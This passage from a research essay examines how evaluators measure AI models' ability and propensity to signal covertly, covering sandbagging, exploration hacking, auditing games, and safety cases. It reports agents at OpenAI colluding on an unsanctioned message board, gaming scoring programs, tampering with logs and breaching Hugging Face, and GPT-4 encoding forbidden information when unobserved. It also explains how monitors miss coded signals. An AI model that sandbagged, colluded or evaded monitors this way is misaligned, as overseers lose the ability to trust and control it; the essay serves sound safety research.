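Here v is the direction in which the model's activity differs between honest and sandbagged answers, h · v is the current position along that direction, and t is the position when the model answers honestly. In one small model, the researchers moved the position from −28 (locked) to 68 (unlocked). Accuracy stayed low until about 61% of the way, near 31, and then rose sharply. Smaller shifts have little effect, which may be why earlier steering failed. For instance, setting the position to zero recovered only 26% of the lost accuracy.

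Setting the position to its honest value recovered 94% to 101% of the lost accuracy in eleven password-locked models, about as much as fine-tuning did. On three models released by Hofstätter and colleagues, it recovered 99%, 94% and 44%. It failed on a circuit-broken model, which disrupted its own processing again after each change.

This method would be hard to apply to signalling. To find v and t, the evaluator needs examples of the model both using an ability and withholding it. The examples can come from a different subject, but Le and colleagues found that v depends on how the model came to sandbag, which an evaluator would not know for a real model. Steering also requires access to the model's internals. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) points out that an evaluator with such access can already bring out hidden abilities by supervised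 fine-tuning.

### The auditing games

In these experiments, the researchers already knew that the models were sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether evaluators could detect sandbagging without being told which models were doing it. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. A blue team of similar size had to identify which models sandbagged and on which tasks. The blue team could compare each model with a small reference model that it knew to be honest.

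In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine their internal activity. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. To succeed, it had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to both sandbaggers and at most 50% to the other three models, and give understandable evidence for each accusation.

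| Model | What the red team had made | Blue team's estimate, phase one | Blue team's estimate, phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, with odd habits of speech | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, sometimes changed language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest copy of the reference model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

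The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it recommended Cedar as the only model fit for use. The rules rewarded confident answers, so the team may have exaggerated its estimates, but it was wrong about all three honest models. One of them, Yew, was essentially the reference model with extra layers that did nothing except make it look larger. The team expected a model of that size to do better, and found Yew's ordinary mistakes suspicious.

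Prompting was especially misleading because it improved some honest models more than it improved Cedar. Probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, correctly pointed to Cedar. But they also gave false alarms on honest models, and the team did not trust them enough to rely on them. After the game, the researchers added random noise to the weights of the two sandbaggers to try to disrupt the sandbagging. At the best noise level, accuracy rose by an average of 9% on tasks where they sandbagged and 4% on tasks where they did not, too small a difference to identify a sandbagger reliably.

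The most effective method was fine-tuning on one example of another model solving a task from the evaluation. This raised Cedar's scores above the level it reached with its password. The team ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking exercises, but a later experiment showed that it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points, compared with 13 for the password. Part of the increase therefore did not come from hidden ability. Some honest models improved too, including Baobab, which gained ten points on difficult science questions.

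Improvement after training is therefore weak evidence of sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues advise developers to focus for now on removing any sandbagging, which may be easier than detecting it. This advice suits an evaluator who wants an upper limit on a model's signalling ability, because a score that includes all the ability training can bring out is useful whether or not the model was holding back.

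The games involved only ten models, five of them from a practice round, and one blue team, which is too few to estimate an error rate. The red team directly trained its models to sandbag, so the models did not need to reason about doing so. A model that decided for itself to sandbag might reveal this in its written reasoning, but it might also adapt to attempts to bring out its ability.

### Underperforming on the training tasks

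According to Redwood Research, an evaluator can rely on fine-tuning to remove sandbagging when the model underperforms during training as well as during the test, the training penalises it for underperforming, and the penalty changes its behaviour.

To show how the requirement about training tasks can fail, Redwood imagines a developer with ten dangerous tasks, including collusion and evading monitors. The developer randomly chooses five for training and keeps the rest for the test. Collusion ends up in the test, and the model does badly at it. The model may still be able to collude. It may have sandbagged only on collusion, because that ability has special strategic value, in which case there was no sandbagging on the five training tasks for training to remove.

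With one collusion task among the ten, there is a 50% chance that it falls in the test half. With three, the chance that all of them do is one in twelve:

(5/10) × (4/9) × (3/8) = 1/12

An evaluator can avoid this risk by putting signalling tasks in both halves, but the tasks in the two halves may need to be very similar. Training Cedar on a science question raised its score on hacking exercises by 17 points because it sandbagged broadly. Training Oak on other tasks had almost no effect on its hacking score. A model could likewise hide its ability to signal through computer code but not through ordinary prose, and training it on prose would then leave the sandbagging in place.

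Training and testing a model on the same kind of signalling makes it harder to tell whether training revealed an ability or taught it. But testing on a different scheme from the one used in training may miss selective sandbagging. An evaluator who needs a cautious upper limit on the model's signalling ability should use the same kind for both and accept that the result may be too high.

Models may also recognise text they did not write. Redwood warns that a model could imitate other people's demonstrations faithfully during training, then underperform again when it writes its own answers. This is a greater concern for a sender, which writes a full message, than for a receiver, which only has to name a word. Redwood mentions a possible remedy: building the demonstrations by replacing irregular pieces of the model's own text with human writing, so that the model cannot predict which parts are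 its own.

### Whether training penalises holding back

One part of signalling, getting the secret to the receiver, is easy to grade. The evaluator knows the secret, so a program can compare it with the receiver's answer and lower the reward for each mistake. Nobody has to judge the quality of the work, as they would with an essay or a research plan.

Concealment is more difficult because the grade depends on the observer. Suppose a model can send crude signals or subtle ones, and the receiver always reads both correctly. These are the shares that get past two observers:

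| | Weak observer | Strong observer |
|---|---|---|
| Crude signals | 95% | 5% |
| Subtle signals | 95% | 60% |

If a model is trained against a weak observer that misses both crude and subtle signals, it earns the same reward for either kind, so it loses no reward by withholding the subtle ones. An evaluator might then test it against a strong observer, see a success rate of 5%, and wrongly conclude that the model cannot do better. If the model were trained against the strong observer, holding back would reduce its reward, but its score would still be little guide to how well it could do against an even stronger observer.

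Supervised fine-tuning has a related weakness, since it rewards a model for matching the demonstrations. People may be unable to guess which kinds of steganography a model is best at, as Redwood has warned, and so may demonstrate a mediocre scheme. A model that could do much better then gets no reward for showing it. Greenblatt and colleagues used mediocre demonstrations, and their results show how large the shortfall can be, even in tasks where good answers exist.

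### Whether training then removes the sandbagging

Redwood expects supervised fine-tuning to remove most sandbagging quickly because "do not sandbag" is a simple lesson that should take few examples to learn. Fine-tuning might not remove sandbagging that is very rare. If a model holds back on ten of 5,000 training tasks, those ten have little effect on its overall training score, even if they include the only tasks about signalling.

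A model could also avoid using its ability during reinforcement learning so that there is nothing to reinforce. Researchers call this exploration hacking. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this and then tried to recover the hidden abilities.

The reinforcement learning they used compares several attempts at the same problem. Each attempt's influence on the model is roughly

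A = (r − average reward) / spread of rewards

where r is its own reward. If none of the attempts uses the hidden ability, the rewards are either all the same, which teaches the model nothing, or differ for reasons unrelated to that ability.

In one experiment, a model's code normally passed about 65% of tests, but only about 20% when the model saw a sign that it was in a safety evaluation. Rewarding the model for passing tests did not restore its performance, though it did work on a version with less training in holding back. In another experiment, on biology questions, the accuracy of a model trained to hold back fell during training that rewarded accuracy. Models that were only instructed to underperform were much easier to restore. On a task that involved writing efficient code, one of them returned to normal within 100 training steps, while a model trained to resist recovery stayed low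 for more than 500.

Supervised fine-tuning reversed the resistance in both experiments where the researchers tried it. It took ten steps for the biology questions and about 100 for the most strongly locked coding model. The coding examples came from a smaller model, and the researchers kept only its best answers. An evaluator of signalling could filter examples similarly, by accuracy and by whether an observer flagged them, but this would not help if no available model could produce excellent examples.

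Jang and colleagues also found that detailed rewards made it harder for models to resist reinforcement learning. In a signalling test, an evaluator can give detailed rewards by counting correct bits. If a model lets part of its ability show and recovers six bits out of eight, the attempt would earn nothing under a reward for whole messages, but a reward for each correct bit would make such attempts more frequent. Greenblatt and colleagues had found only a modest benefit from finer rewards, though their models were not trained to resist reinforcement learning. To reward concealment in similar detail, the evaluator could replace the observer's yes-or-no verdict with a suspicion score.

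Redwood also proposes naming a strategy and telling the model to try it. For signalling, this would cover only the strategies that people can think of. Jang and colleagues used 14-billion-parameter models from one family and one form of reinforcement learning. Other training might overcome the resistance, and larger models might resist in ways that are harder to detect.

None of these experiments involved hiding an ability to signal. Researchers could test this by teaching a model to signal, locking that ability behind a password, and checking which methods recover it. They would then know the model's true score, which no one knows for an ordinary model.

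### Two models that can both hold back

In most ability tests, only one model can underperform, but a signalling test needs a sender and a receiver, and the score falls if either holds back. If each succeeds at its part 90% of the time, independently of the other, the pair succeeds in 81% of attempts. If the receiver deliberately lowers its rate to 20%, the pair succeeds in only 18%, although the sender is doing as well as before.

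An evaluator can look for hidden signalling ability by testing each model with several partners. If other receivers can read a sender's messages, the first receiver caused the low score, but this doesn't show whether that receiver was unwilling or unable to read them. In the test by Tailor and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 read far fewer messages than Gemini 3.5 Flash, and sandbagging isn't needed to explain that result. Using a program to check the messages avoids the problem because it won't underperform on purpose, but someone has to know the code to write the program.

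Holding back is also harder to train away when both models do it. Suppose each model independently makes a genuine effort in one attempt in 100. Both will do so in only about one attempt in 10,000, so a training run of 10,000 attempts will contain about one success to reward. If one of them always cooperates, the run will contain about 100. Training one model at a time with a cooperative partner may therefore work better. However, copies of the same model may make an effort in the same situations, so these figures could be far off when a model signals to itself.

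The observer may also be a model, and it too can underperform. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes hiding a dangerous ability in an evaluation from holding back on safety work such as monitoring. An observer that holds back during a signalling test makes the other models look better at concealment than they are. It is more dangerous if the observer tries hard in the test but not in later use, because more signals will then get through than the test predicted.

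### How likely sandbagging is

This effort would be unnecessary if the model were not sandbagging. Redwood thought that models at the time could not sandbag only on selected tasks, so prompting a helpful-only version would be enough. It said these models could barely do the deceptive reasoning required and were unlikely to do it reliably, but noted that nobody had investigated this rigorously.

That assessment is now out of date. Oak showed that a model can hold back on one kind of task while performing normally on others, although people had trained it to do so. Jang and colleagues tested more advanced models without such training. When told only that they were in training, the models rarely tried to influence the outcome by underperforming. When the researchers also gave them a motive and a strategy, accuracy on questions about dangerous biology and other hazards fell by up to about 58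 percentage points for Gemini 3.0 Pro and 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In a further experiment, twelve models could learn about their training by reading files in their working environment. A judging model classified 17.9% of attempts as exploration hacking when the files contained the least information and 23.3% when they contained the most. With 240 attempts in each condition, the difference could be due to chance. Many models reasoned about the training and then answered as well as they could. Jang and colleagues conclude that current models lack the natural propensity for exploration hacking. Still, 17.9% is not negligible, and the scenarios gave models a reason to underperform, so the rate does not show how often models would sandbag in an ordinary signalling test. To hold back only in tests, a model must also recognise when it is being tested.

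Redwood offers some reassurance by arguing that sandbagging well is difficult. A model that holds back on only a few tasks may leave a noticeable gap in its abilities, while one that holds back on many is more likely to have the habit removed by training. But evaluators will notice the gap only if they know roughly how well the model should do. *Propensities Please* (2026) similarly points out that measuring sandbagging requires comparing a model's performance with its true ability, which may be unknown.

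Expected scores are especially uncertain for signalling. Motwani and colleagues found that some signalling scores closely followed general ability, so a model that scored far below that pattern would deserve a closer look. But they tested only six models, and GPT-4 did much worse with one standard code than with another that most people would find harder. Such gaps can evidently occur without any sign of sandbagging, so an evaluator who treated every one as suspicious would repeat the blue team's mistake with Yew.

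## Whether signalling on request predicts signalling without a request

Suppose an evaluator has accounted for sandbagging and measured how well two models can signal to each other when asked. A developer who plans to use the models for ordinary work wants to know whether that score predicts whether they will signal when nobody asks.

The evidence comes from models given different amounts of instruction or incentive to signal. Some tests give the models a code and tell them to use it, while others let them choose the code. In other cases, the models have only a reason to signal, or neither a reason nor instructions. Karpov and colleagues (2025) covered several of these conditions in *The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models*. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) studied agents with and without orders to collude in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*.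 Between May and July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI used a message board that nobody had asked them to set up.

| What the models were asked to do | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Signal, with a given code | Tailor and colleagues | The best receiver read 157 of 158 correctly encoded messages |
| Signal, with varying guidance | Karpov and colleagues, prompted tests | At best, 65% of secrets arrived undetected |
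| Signal, with a code of their own | Shirnin and Kudelya, two-word game | The best model succeeded on 92% of pairs |
| Signal, with a code of their own | Rose and colleagues, blackjack | Monitors could not pick out the colluding sessions without examples |
| Nothing, but they had a reason to signal | Motwani and colleagues, inside information | GPT-4 shared forbidden information in code under some conditions |
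| Nothing, but they had a reason to signal | Motwani and colleagues, hiring | The models tried to avoid penalties but could not hide a single bit |
| Nothing, but hiding was likely | Karpov and colleagues, scenarios | Rudimentary ability |
| Nothing | Rose and colleagues, mutual checking | At least one agent colluded in 229 of 480 rounds |
| Nothing | Agents at OpenAI | About 1,200 agents used the message board |

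The models, tasks and observers also differ between rows, so the table cannot show how much difference the request made. The last two rows do not measure covert signalling.

### When someone asks

In their prompted tests, Karpov and colleagues told models to hide a secret in ordinary text and counted how often it reached the receiver undetected. Some prompts let the models exchange several messages before hiding anything, and one set the task in a game with several rounds. The best result was 65%, with 24-bit secrets, which a receiver would guess correctly about once in 17 million attempts.

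The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train openly available models. One part of the system turned a secret into text, another tried to recover it, and accurate recovery earned a reward. The best success rate was 60%, similar to the best prompted result, but these secrets had only four bits, so a guess would be right one time in 16. If all secrets were equally likely, Fano's inequality implies that messages carried at least 14.7 bits each in the best prompted result and at least 1.5 in the best trained one.

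Karpov and colleagues concluded that the models' abilities were rudimentary but that explicit guidance on the method markedly increased how much they could hide. A test that supplies such guidance may therefore overstate how much the same models could hide if they had to find a method themselves, even setting aside whether they would try.

Rose and colleagues let the models choose how to signal. In their blackjack test, two of the four agents at the table had instructions to collude. One tracked the cards, and the other used its partner's signals to decide how much to bet. Before each session of eight hands, the two could agree on a new code in a private channel that the monitor couldn't read. The researchers ran 20 sessions with collusion and 20 without.

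Claude models that read the table talk could not tell the two kinds of session apart unless they first saw examples. Even with examples of collusion from another task, Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of the 20 colluding sessions. With so few sessions, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 32% to 77%.

The researchers told the agents to cooperate in secret, and the agents devised the code themselves. Clubic stresses in its report on the study that the agents did not spontaneously decide to cheat. The result is good evidence that agents can devise a code that a monitor misses, but it doesn't show whether they would have looked for one without the instruction. Because of the private channel, they also didn't have to agree on a code without contact.

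### A reason but no request

Motwani and colleagues came closer to testing a propensity in an experiment where they told GPT-4 not to share inside information with a user. In most versions, the prompt included a ready-made code, presented as news about how language models communicate, but no instruction to use it.

The researchers varied what the prompt said about the rules and the overseer:

| Order not to share | Overseer | Code in the prompt | What GPT-4 did |
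|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Watching | No | Refused |
| Yes | Watching, no information about its access to the code | Yes | Refused |
| Yes | Watching, with access to the code | Yes | Refused |
| Yes | Watching, without access to the code | Yes | Shared the information in code |
| Yes | Not mentioned | Yes | Shared the information in code |
| No | Not mentioned | Yes | Shared the information in code |

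Motwani and colleagues conclude that the agent sought to collude only when it knew it would not be caught. The first five rows fit this interpretation, and the agent behaved the same way when the prompt stated that the situation was real and not a game. The researchers suspect the cause is training to provide useful information, which would mean the agent was trying to help the user.

The last row suggests another explanation. The agent had no rule to break and no overseer to avoid, yet it still answered in code. It may have done so partly because the prompt contained a code, much as a model copies the style of an example. The prompt also made covert signalling much easier by supplying the code and, in one version, by stating that the overseer lacked it. Another version allowed the agent to convey things through a topic that the overseer ignored, which is close to a request.

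Motwani and colleagues call the case study qualitative and give example exchanges instead of rates. The study is evidence that an agent can covertly break a rule without being told to, but not of how often this happens. They also did not test whether another model, in place of the human user, would have noticed an unexpected message.

In their second experiment, they fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5-Turbo on biased hiring decisions, in which every candidate from a particular university got the same result. They did not give the copies a ready-made code. Each copy saw a different part of two applications, and only one could see the university. The copies exchanged messages and voted, and both lost reward if they disagreed, so the one that could see the university had a reason to tell the other.

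Without an overseer, the model passed the information on indirectly. The researchers then added an overseer that penalised any sign of bias and any mention of a university or company. The models changed their messages to avoid the penalties, but they could not covertly convey even the one bit that identified the university. GPT-4 also failed to do this.

The models in this experiment seem to have been inclined to signal covertly but unable to do so. When instructed to coordinate past an overseer, GPT-4 had succeeded 26% of the time. That was a very different task, but a moderate success rate on request evidently did not guarantee success when the models had to infer that hiding a message would help.

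The failure is less reassuring now than in 2024, because Gemini 3.1 Pro's score in the two-word game suggests that a recent model with the same incentive might also have the ability.

Karpov and colleagues also tested scenarios in which models were likely to hide their reasoning without being prompted. They looked at whether the models intended to hide it and how well they did so. Separating the two is useful because a count of successful hidden messages would miss a model that tried and failed. However, their main conclusion from all the tests is about ability, and it does not give a rate at which models would hide information in ordinary use. Experiments that reward hidden signals, such as those by Mathew and colleagues, also give models a reason to signal without asking them to, but they show what training can produce rather than what an existing model is inclined to do.

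### Agreeing without contact

Two models that cannot agree on a code in advance may still arrive at the same one through a focal point. Similarly, two people who have to meet in an unfamiliar city but haven't arranged a place might both go to the main railway station, because each expects the other to think of it.

Let pᵢ be the probability that a model makes choice i. Two copies that choose independently will match with probability

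p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

If a model picks evenly from ten numbers, it matches its copy 10% of the time. If it picks seven 70% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine numbers, the chance of a match rises to 50%:

0.7² + 9 × 0.033² ≈ 0.5

Two copies can therefore agree because they are predictable, without reasoning about each other or intending to coordinate. Different models may match much less often. If one picks seven 70% of the time and the other picks three 70% of the time, they match in only about 6% of attempts, less often than if both chose at random.

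Motwani and colleagues measured how often copies of a model agreed on a code without contact:

| Model | Simple code | Complex code | Code written as a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6% | 16% | 12% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8% | 4% | 20% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 12% | 8% | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 | 12% | 6% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 56% | 16% | 22% |

They report that agreement on both simple and complex codes rose with general ability, but these figures support this claim only for simple codes. On complex codes, the small Llama 2 7B did as well as GPT-4. Llama 2 7B also failed every time at encoding and decoding text with two standard codes, so agreeing on a code is a different skill from using one.

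A working code usually involves several choices, and a mismatch in any of them can make the message unreadable. If two models match on each of four independent choices half the time, they match on all four in only about 6% of attempts. *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Rippin, Marshall and colleagues, 2026), a study from Oxford and AISI, found that reaching exact agreement on a code was the main remaining obstacle for agents without prior contact.

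A request makes agreement easier even when it doesn't mention a code, because each model knows that a partner is trying to match its choice. In the test with complex codes, each model also knew that its partner was a copy of itself. Scores from tests in which models are told about a partner may therefore overstate how easily two models would find a code by themselves.

### Collusion without instructions

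Rose and colleagues also tested whether requested and unrequested collusion produce similar internal activity in the models. They trained probes on the agents' internal activity during committee discussions in which some agents had instructions to collude, then applied the probes to new tasks without further training. They measured the probability that a probe would give a colluding case a higher suspicion score than an honest one. Random guessing would give 0.5.

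In the blackjack test, the best method for each of four models scored between 0.99 and 1.00. The researchers then tried the probes where nobody had asked for collusion. Two agents had to accept or reject each other's work, but a software fault kept them from sending enough information for a proper check. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent colluded, which here meant approving work it could not verify.

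The best of five methods scored 0.73 on these rounds, and the next best scored 0.64. The other three scored between 0.49 and 0.51. One possible reason is that the probes had partly learned to recognise the effect of an instruction to collude, which these agents did not receive. If so, requested signalling may be a poor substitute for unrequested signalling, both for building detectors and for predicting behaviour.

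The comparison has other weaknesses. The committee and the blackjack table each had four agents, while this setting had two and a very different task. The approvals may not have been collusion in the usual sense. Only two of the 229 rounds contained any written reasoning about colluding, and Rose and colleagues say they cannot yet tell whether the agents colluded deliberately or just used poor judgement. An agent can approve work it has not checked without sending or receiving any hidden signal.

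### The message board at OpenAI

The agents at OpenAI communicated with each other without being asked to. OpenAI says it intends most agents in training and evaluation to stay isolated, although on some tasks it lets a model delegate work to others and talk to them. OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the first unexpected communication to May 2026.

SC Media (2026), reporting on a talk by two OpenAI employees at the Black Hat security conference, describes how agents came to share a message board. Agents that were stuck on evaluations reasoned that they might find solutions online and tried to reach the internet. While trying, one of them found a place where it could leave files that other agents could read. The agents began using it as a message board to ask for help and share what they had learned. They ran on different models and had different tasks.

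On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and staff traced it to the board. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they decided the evaluation did not need to stop. After agents took over an internal system in early July, OpenAI cut off their access to the board, but the agents soon set up another. They then broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

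#### What moved the agents

Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. In one case, staff had forgotten to upload a file the agent needed. The SC Media report also says agents reasoned that helping the group could save everyone time. One agent recognised that attacking an outside system was beyond its intended task, but continued because the task was impossible and its "peers" were doing it.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work by three outside investigators at OpenAI's offices. Two were from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says the agents found a way to cheat on every task in a cybersecurity evaluation within four hours, then spent days working together on ways to make the scoring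 program accept the cheats.

OpenAI's explanation is similar. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI* quotes the company as naming four causes: exploiting flaws in how tasks are scored, persisting with tasks that seem impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. The third describes the behaviour more than it explains it. The other three suggest that the agents used the board because it helped them complete their tasks or get a good score. None of them requires a goal of communicating in secret for its own sake.

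#### Whether the agents disguised their messages

News reports often call the board secret. The published descriptions better fit messages that few people knew where to find than messages disguised as something else. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) describes agents saving files of notes for one another, and the SC Media report describes readable files in an unexpected place. Staff traced the suspicious activity to the board after a tool alerted them.

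Greenblatt says that the agents' efforts to fool the scoring program included attempts to tamper with logs. This is evidence that they were willing to conceal cheating, but tampering with logs is different from disguising a message to another agent.

The agents colluded by Motwani and colleagues' definitions, but there is no good evidence that they used steganography. They most likely wrote openly where nobody was paying much attention.

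This conclusion is less certain for May and June than for the main period of the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. Agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and three people could not have read them all closely in six days. A quick reading could have missed any hidden meanings. A reader's comment on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* also criticises the very restrictive terms OpenAI set for the investigators' access.

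#### How common the behaviour was

Infosecurity Magazine reports that 1,206 agents used the board and that more than 700 of them (about 58%) joined the attack. According to the LessWrong version, at least one agent refused after noticing that another was probably uploading malicious files.

These figures do not give a propensity for each agent, because the agents influenced one another. An agent that would never have started a message board might still use one that it found. Suppose each agent has only a 0.1% chance of starting one. In a group of 1,200 independent agents, the chance that at least one does so is

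1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

If an agent in a large group starts a covert channel and most of the others join in, hundreds of agents will be using a channel that hardly any of them would have started. An evaluator who tested one pair at a time would probably see no signalling in several hundred trials. To predict what a large group will do, the evaluator needs to measure both how often agents start a channel and how readily they join an existing one.

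### What each kind of evidence can predict

In the image study of October 2026, researchers asked separate sessions of a model to exchange hidden phrases, and they did. The study is much better evidence of ability than the message board, which is much better evidence of what agents may do unasked.

A reliable finding that two models cannot signal covertly is better evidence of what they will do in deployment than a finding that they can. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that the models can signal covertly, and a 10% chance that they would do so in a particular deployment if they could. Before any test, the chance that they will signal is 5%. It falls to zero if a reliable test shows that they cannot, and rises only to 10% if the test shows that they can.

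Models' ability to signal may also affect their propensity to do so. This seems to have happened when GPT-4, with an overseer watching, shared inside information only once it had a code that the overseer could not read. Suppose models attempt to signal in 5% of cases and succeed in 20% of attempts, so 1% of cases contain a successful signal. If their success rate rises to 80% and nothing else changes, 4% of cases will contain one. If they also start to attempt it in 20% of cases because it now works, 16% will. A developer should therefore measure propensity again whenever the models become better at signalling, rather than just multiply an old estimate by a new success rate.

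The message board also shows that agents that can't use steganography can still communicate without permission if they can write in plain language somewhere that nobody monitors. They only have to agree on where to look, not on a code. A low score on a steganography test would have been no reason to expect OpenAI's agents to stay isolated.

The board shows that agents will start to communicate without a request when this helps with their work, that others will join them, and that they may set up a new channel after losing the old one. Because the agents could post openly, they had little need to hide anything, so the board does not show that they can hide a message from someone reading their posts, or that they would try to. Nor does the incident show whether they would have stopped, moved elsewhere or begun to disguise what they wrote if OpenAI had read every message and penalised what it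 found.

An experiment could test this by giving the same models the same task under three conditions. In the first, they would be instructed to signal. In the second, they would have only a reason to share information they had been told to keep separate. In the third, they would have the same reason but also know that a monitor was reading their messages. If the models stopped sharing the information openly in the third condition but the partner's decisions still depended on it, the evaluator would have good reason to suspect disguised signals and could test for them by rewording the messages.

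Repeating this with many models would show directly whether scores on request predict signalling without a request. If the true correlation between the two were 0.5, an evaluator would need about 29 models for an 80% chance of distinguishing it from zero at the usual 5% significance level. Versions of the same model would provide less evidence than unrelated models, since they probably share abilities and tendencies.

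## How test results should count in a safety case

Evidence about a model's ability, tendencies and training is useful to a developer only if it helps them decide whether to use the model. A safety case sets out the reasoning behind that decision. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power used safety cases before AI developers did.

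### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement about the system, for example that two models cannot pass a password to each other without the monitor noticing. Evidence is what the developer has observed, such as the score in a signalling test. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Two evaluators may agree that a pair of models succeeded in 2% of attempts but disagree about whether the models could succeed more often. They disagree about the argument, so running the same test again will not settle it.

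*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* lists several types of argument, including comparative ones. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 notes that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. A comparison about covert signalling would need to use signalling scores, since a model that is no more capable overall may still be better at hiding information.

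*Safety Cases* (2024) sets out four arguments that developers can use for advanced AI:

- **Inability:** the systems could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
- **Control:** they could not cause one with the developer's control measures in place.
- **Trustworthiness:** they could cause substantial harm but behave as they should.
- **Deference:** credible AI advisers judge the systems to be safe.

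The later arguments on the list are for more powerful systems. Deference is a poor fit for covert signalling because the adviser is also a model. If the adviser is a copy of the system it is judging, or exchanges messages with that system, the developer first has to rule out collusion between them.

Other researchers have applied safety cases to particular dangers. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) covers scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) gives a template for arguing that a model cannot carry out dangerous cyberattacks.

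### The inability argument for covert signalling

Suppose two models exchange 20,000 messages a week, and the harm is that one of them passes the other an eight-character password, or 64 bits, within a week. An inability argument would need these premises:

1. To do the harm, the models must pass at least 64 hidden bits in a week.
2. In the test, they succeeded too rarely to reach 64 bits even if they tried to signal in every message.
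3. The evaluator's prompts and training brought out the best that the models could do.
4. The models did not hold back.
5. In use, the models will have no better tools, and face no weaker monitor, than in the test.
6. They will exchange messages only with partners that the evaluator has tested.
7. Nobody will train them further.

If all seven are true, the models cannot do this harm by covert signalling.

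How hard it is to support the first premise depends on the harm. If each successful message conveys three bits and the receiver can piece them together, leaking the password takes about 21 successes, or 0.11% of 20,000 messages. But if the harm needs only a hidden "yes" at the right moment, one success is enough, and hardly any test could show that the models would never manage it.

The test score directly supports only the second premise. The third can fail because of poor elicitation. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 read few messages until Tailor and colleagues explained how to extract the secret.

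Sandbagging would make the fourth premise false. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its GPT-6 Astra model reports that when researchers pushed the model to evade monitors, it could underperform in evaluations without being detected. A low signalling score from such a model is weak evidence that it cannot signal covertly, unless the evaluator has also trained it with a penalty for holding back and that training has changed its behaviour.

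The fifth premise fails if the models get a tool that the evaluator left out. For example, GPT-4 could do a standard kind of encryption only when it could run code. The sixth fails if a better reader joins the system. The seventh can fail quickly, since even a fairly small model can learn to hide information with little training.

These doubts add up. An evaluator who is 90% confident in each of the last five premises, and has no reason to link them, should be only 59% confident that all five are true:

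0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

### How large a margin

A developer can allow for some of these gaps by requiring the test score to be well below the dangerous level. If D is the dangerous success rate and s is the highest rate compatible with the test results, then

margin = D / s

The margin is large enough if it exceeds the combined effect of everything that could make the models signal better in use than in the test. Two results from Tailor and colleagues suggest how large such effects can be. The explanation multiplied Claude Haiku 4.5's score by about 11, and replacing it with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the receiver multiplied the number of recovered secrets by 157. In the password example, D is 0.11%, and a margin for each gap would require the following:

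| Gap to cover | Margin | Highest acceptable success rate | Attempts needed without one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.11% | 2,800 |
| A better explanation of the task | 11 | 0.0097% | 31,000 |
| A better partner | 157 | 0.00068% | 440,000 |

These multipliers come from single experiments and could be larger or smaller for other models. Even so, the last row shows that a margin is an inefficient way to allow for unknown partners. It would be much more efficient to test the partners and tools the models will actually have, and keep the margin for the chance that a better prompt exists.

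No margin protects against sandbagging, because a model that deliberately underperforms may be able to choose its score. A very low score is then no more reassuring than a moderately low one. A margin does protect against improvement from later training, but only for a limited time. If training doubled a model's success rate every six months, an elevenfold margin would last about 21 months. The improvement may also come suddenly, as GPT-5.5's success at the packing puzzle suggests.

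The two-word game and the image study suggest that the inability argument no longer holds for simple signalling by the strongest models, unless the monitor in use is much better than those in published tests.

An inability argument may still work for harms that require a long chain of hidden reasoning. OpenAI has seen no evidence that GPT-6 Astra conceals reasoning inside text about something else, and suggests that the risk of evasion may therefore be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. A developer could claim that its models can't secretly coordinate a complicated plan, while accepting that the same models could secretly send each other a password.

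### When the models are able to signal

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) predicts that inability and control arguments will eventually fail, because both require a system's abilities to stay below some level. An inability argument fails when the system becomes capable of the harm. A control argument depends on showing that a red team attacks at least as well as the system could, which is hard once the system's abilities are comparable to those of human experts. Developers will then have to argue that the system reliably behaves as intended in deployment.

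OpenAI has begun to let outsiders examine arguments of this sort. In November 2026, it signed agreements with four organisations, one of which, Apollo Research, will assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will examine:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
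- Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
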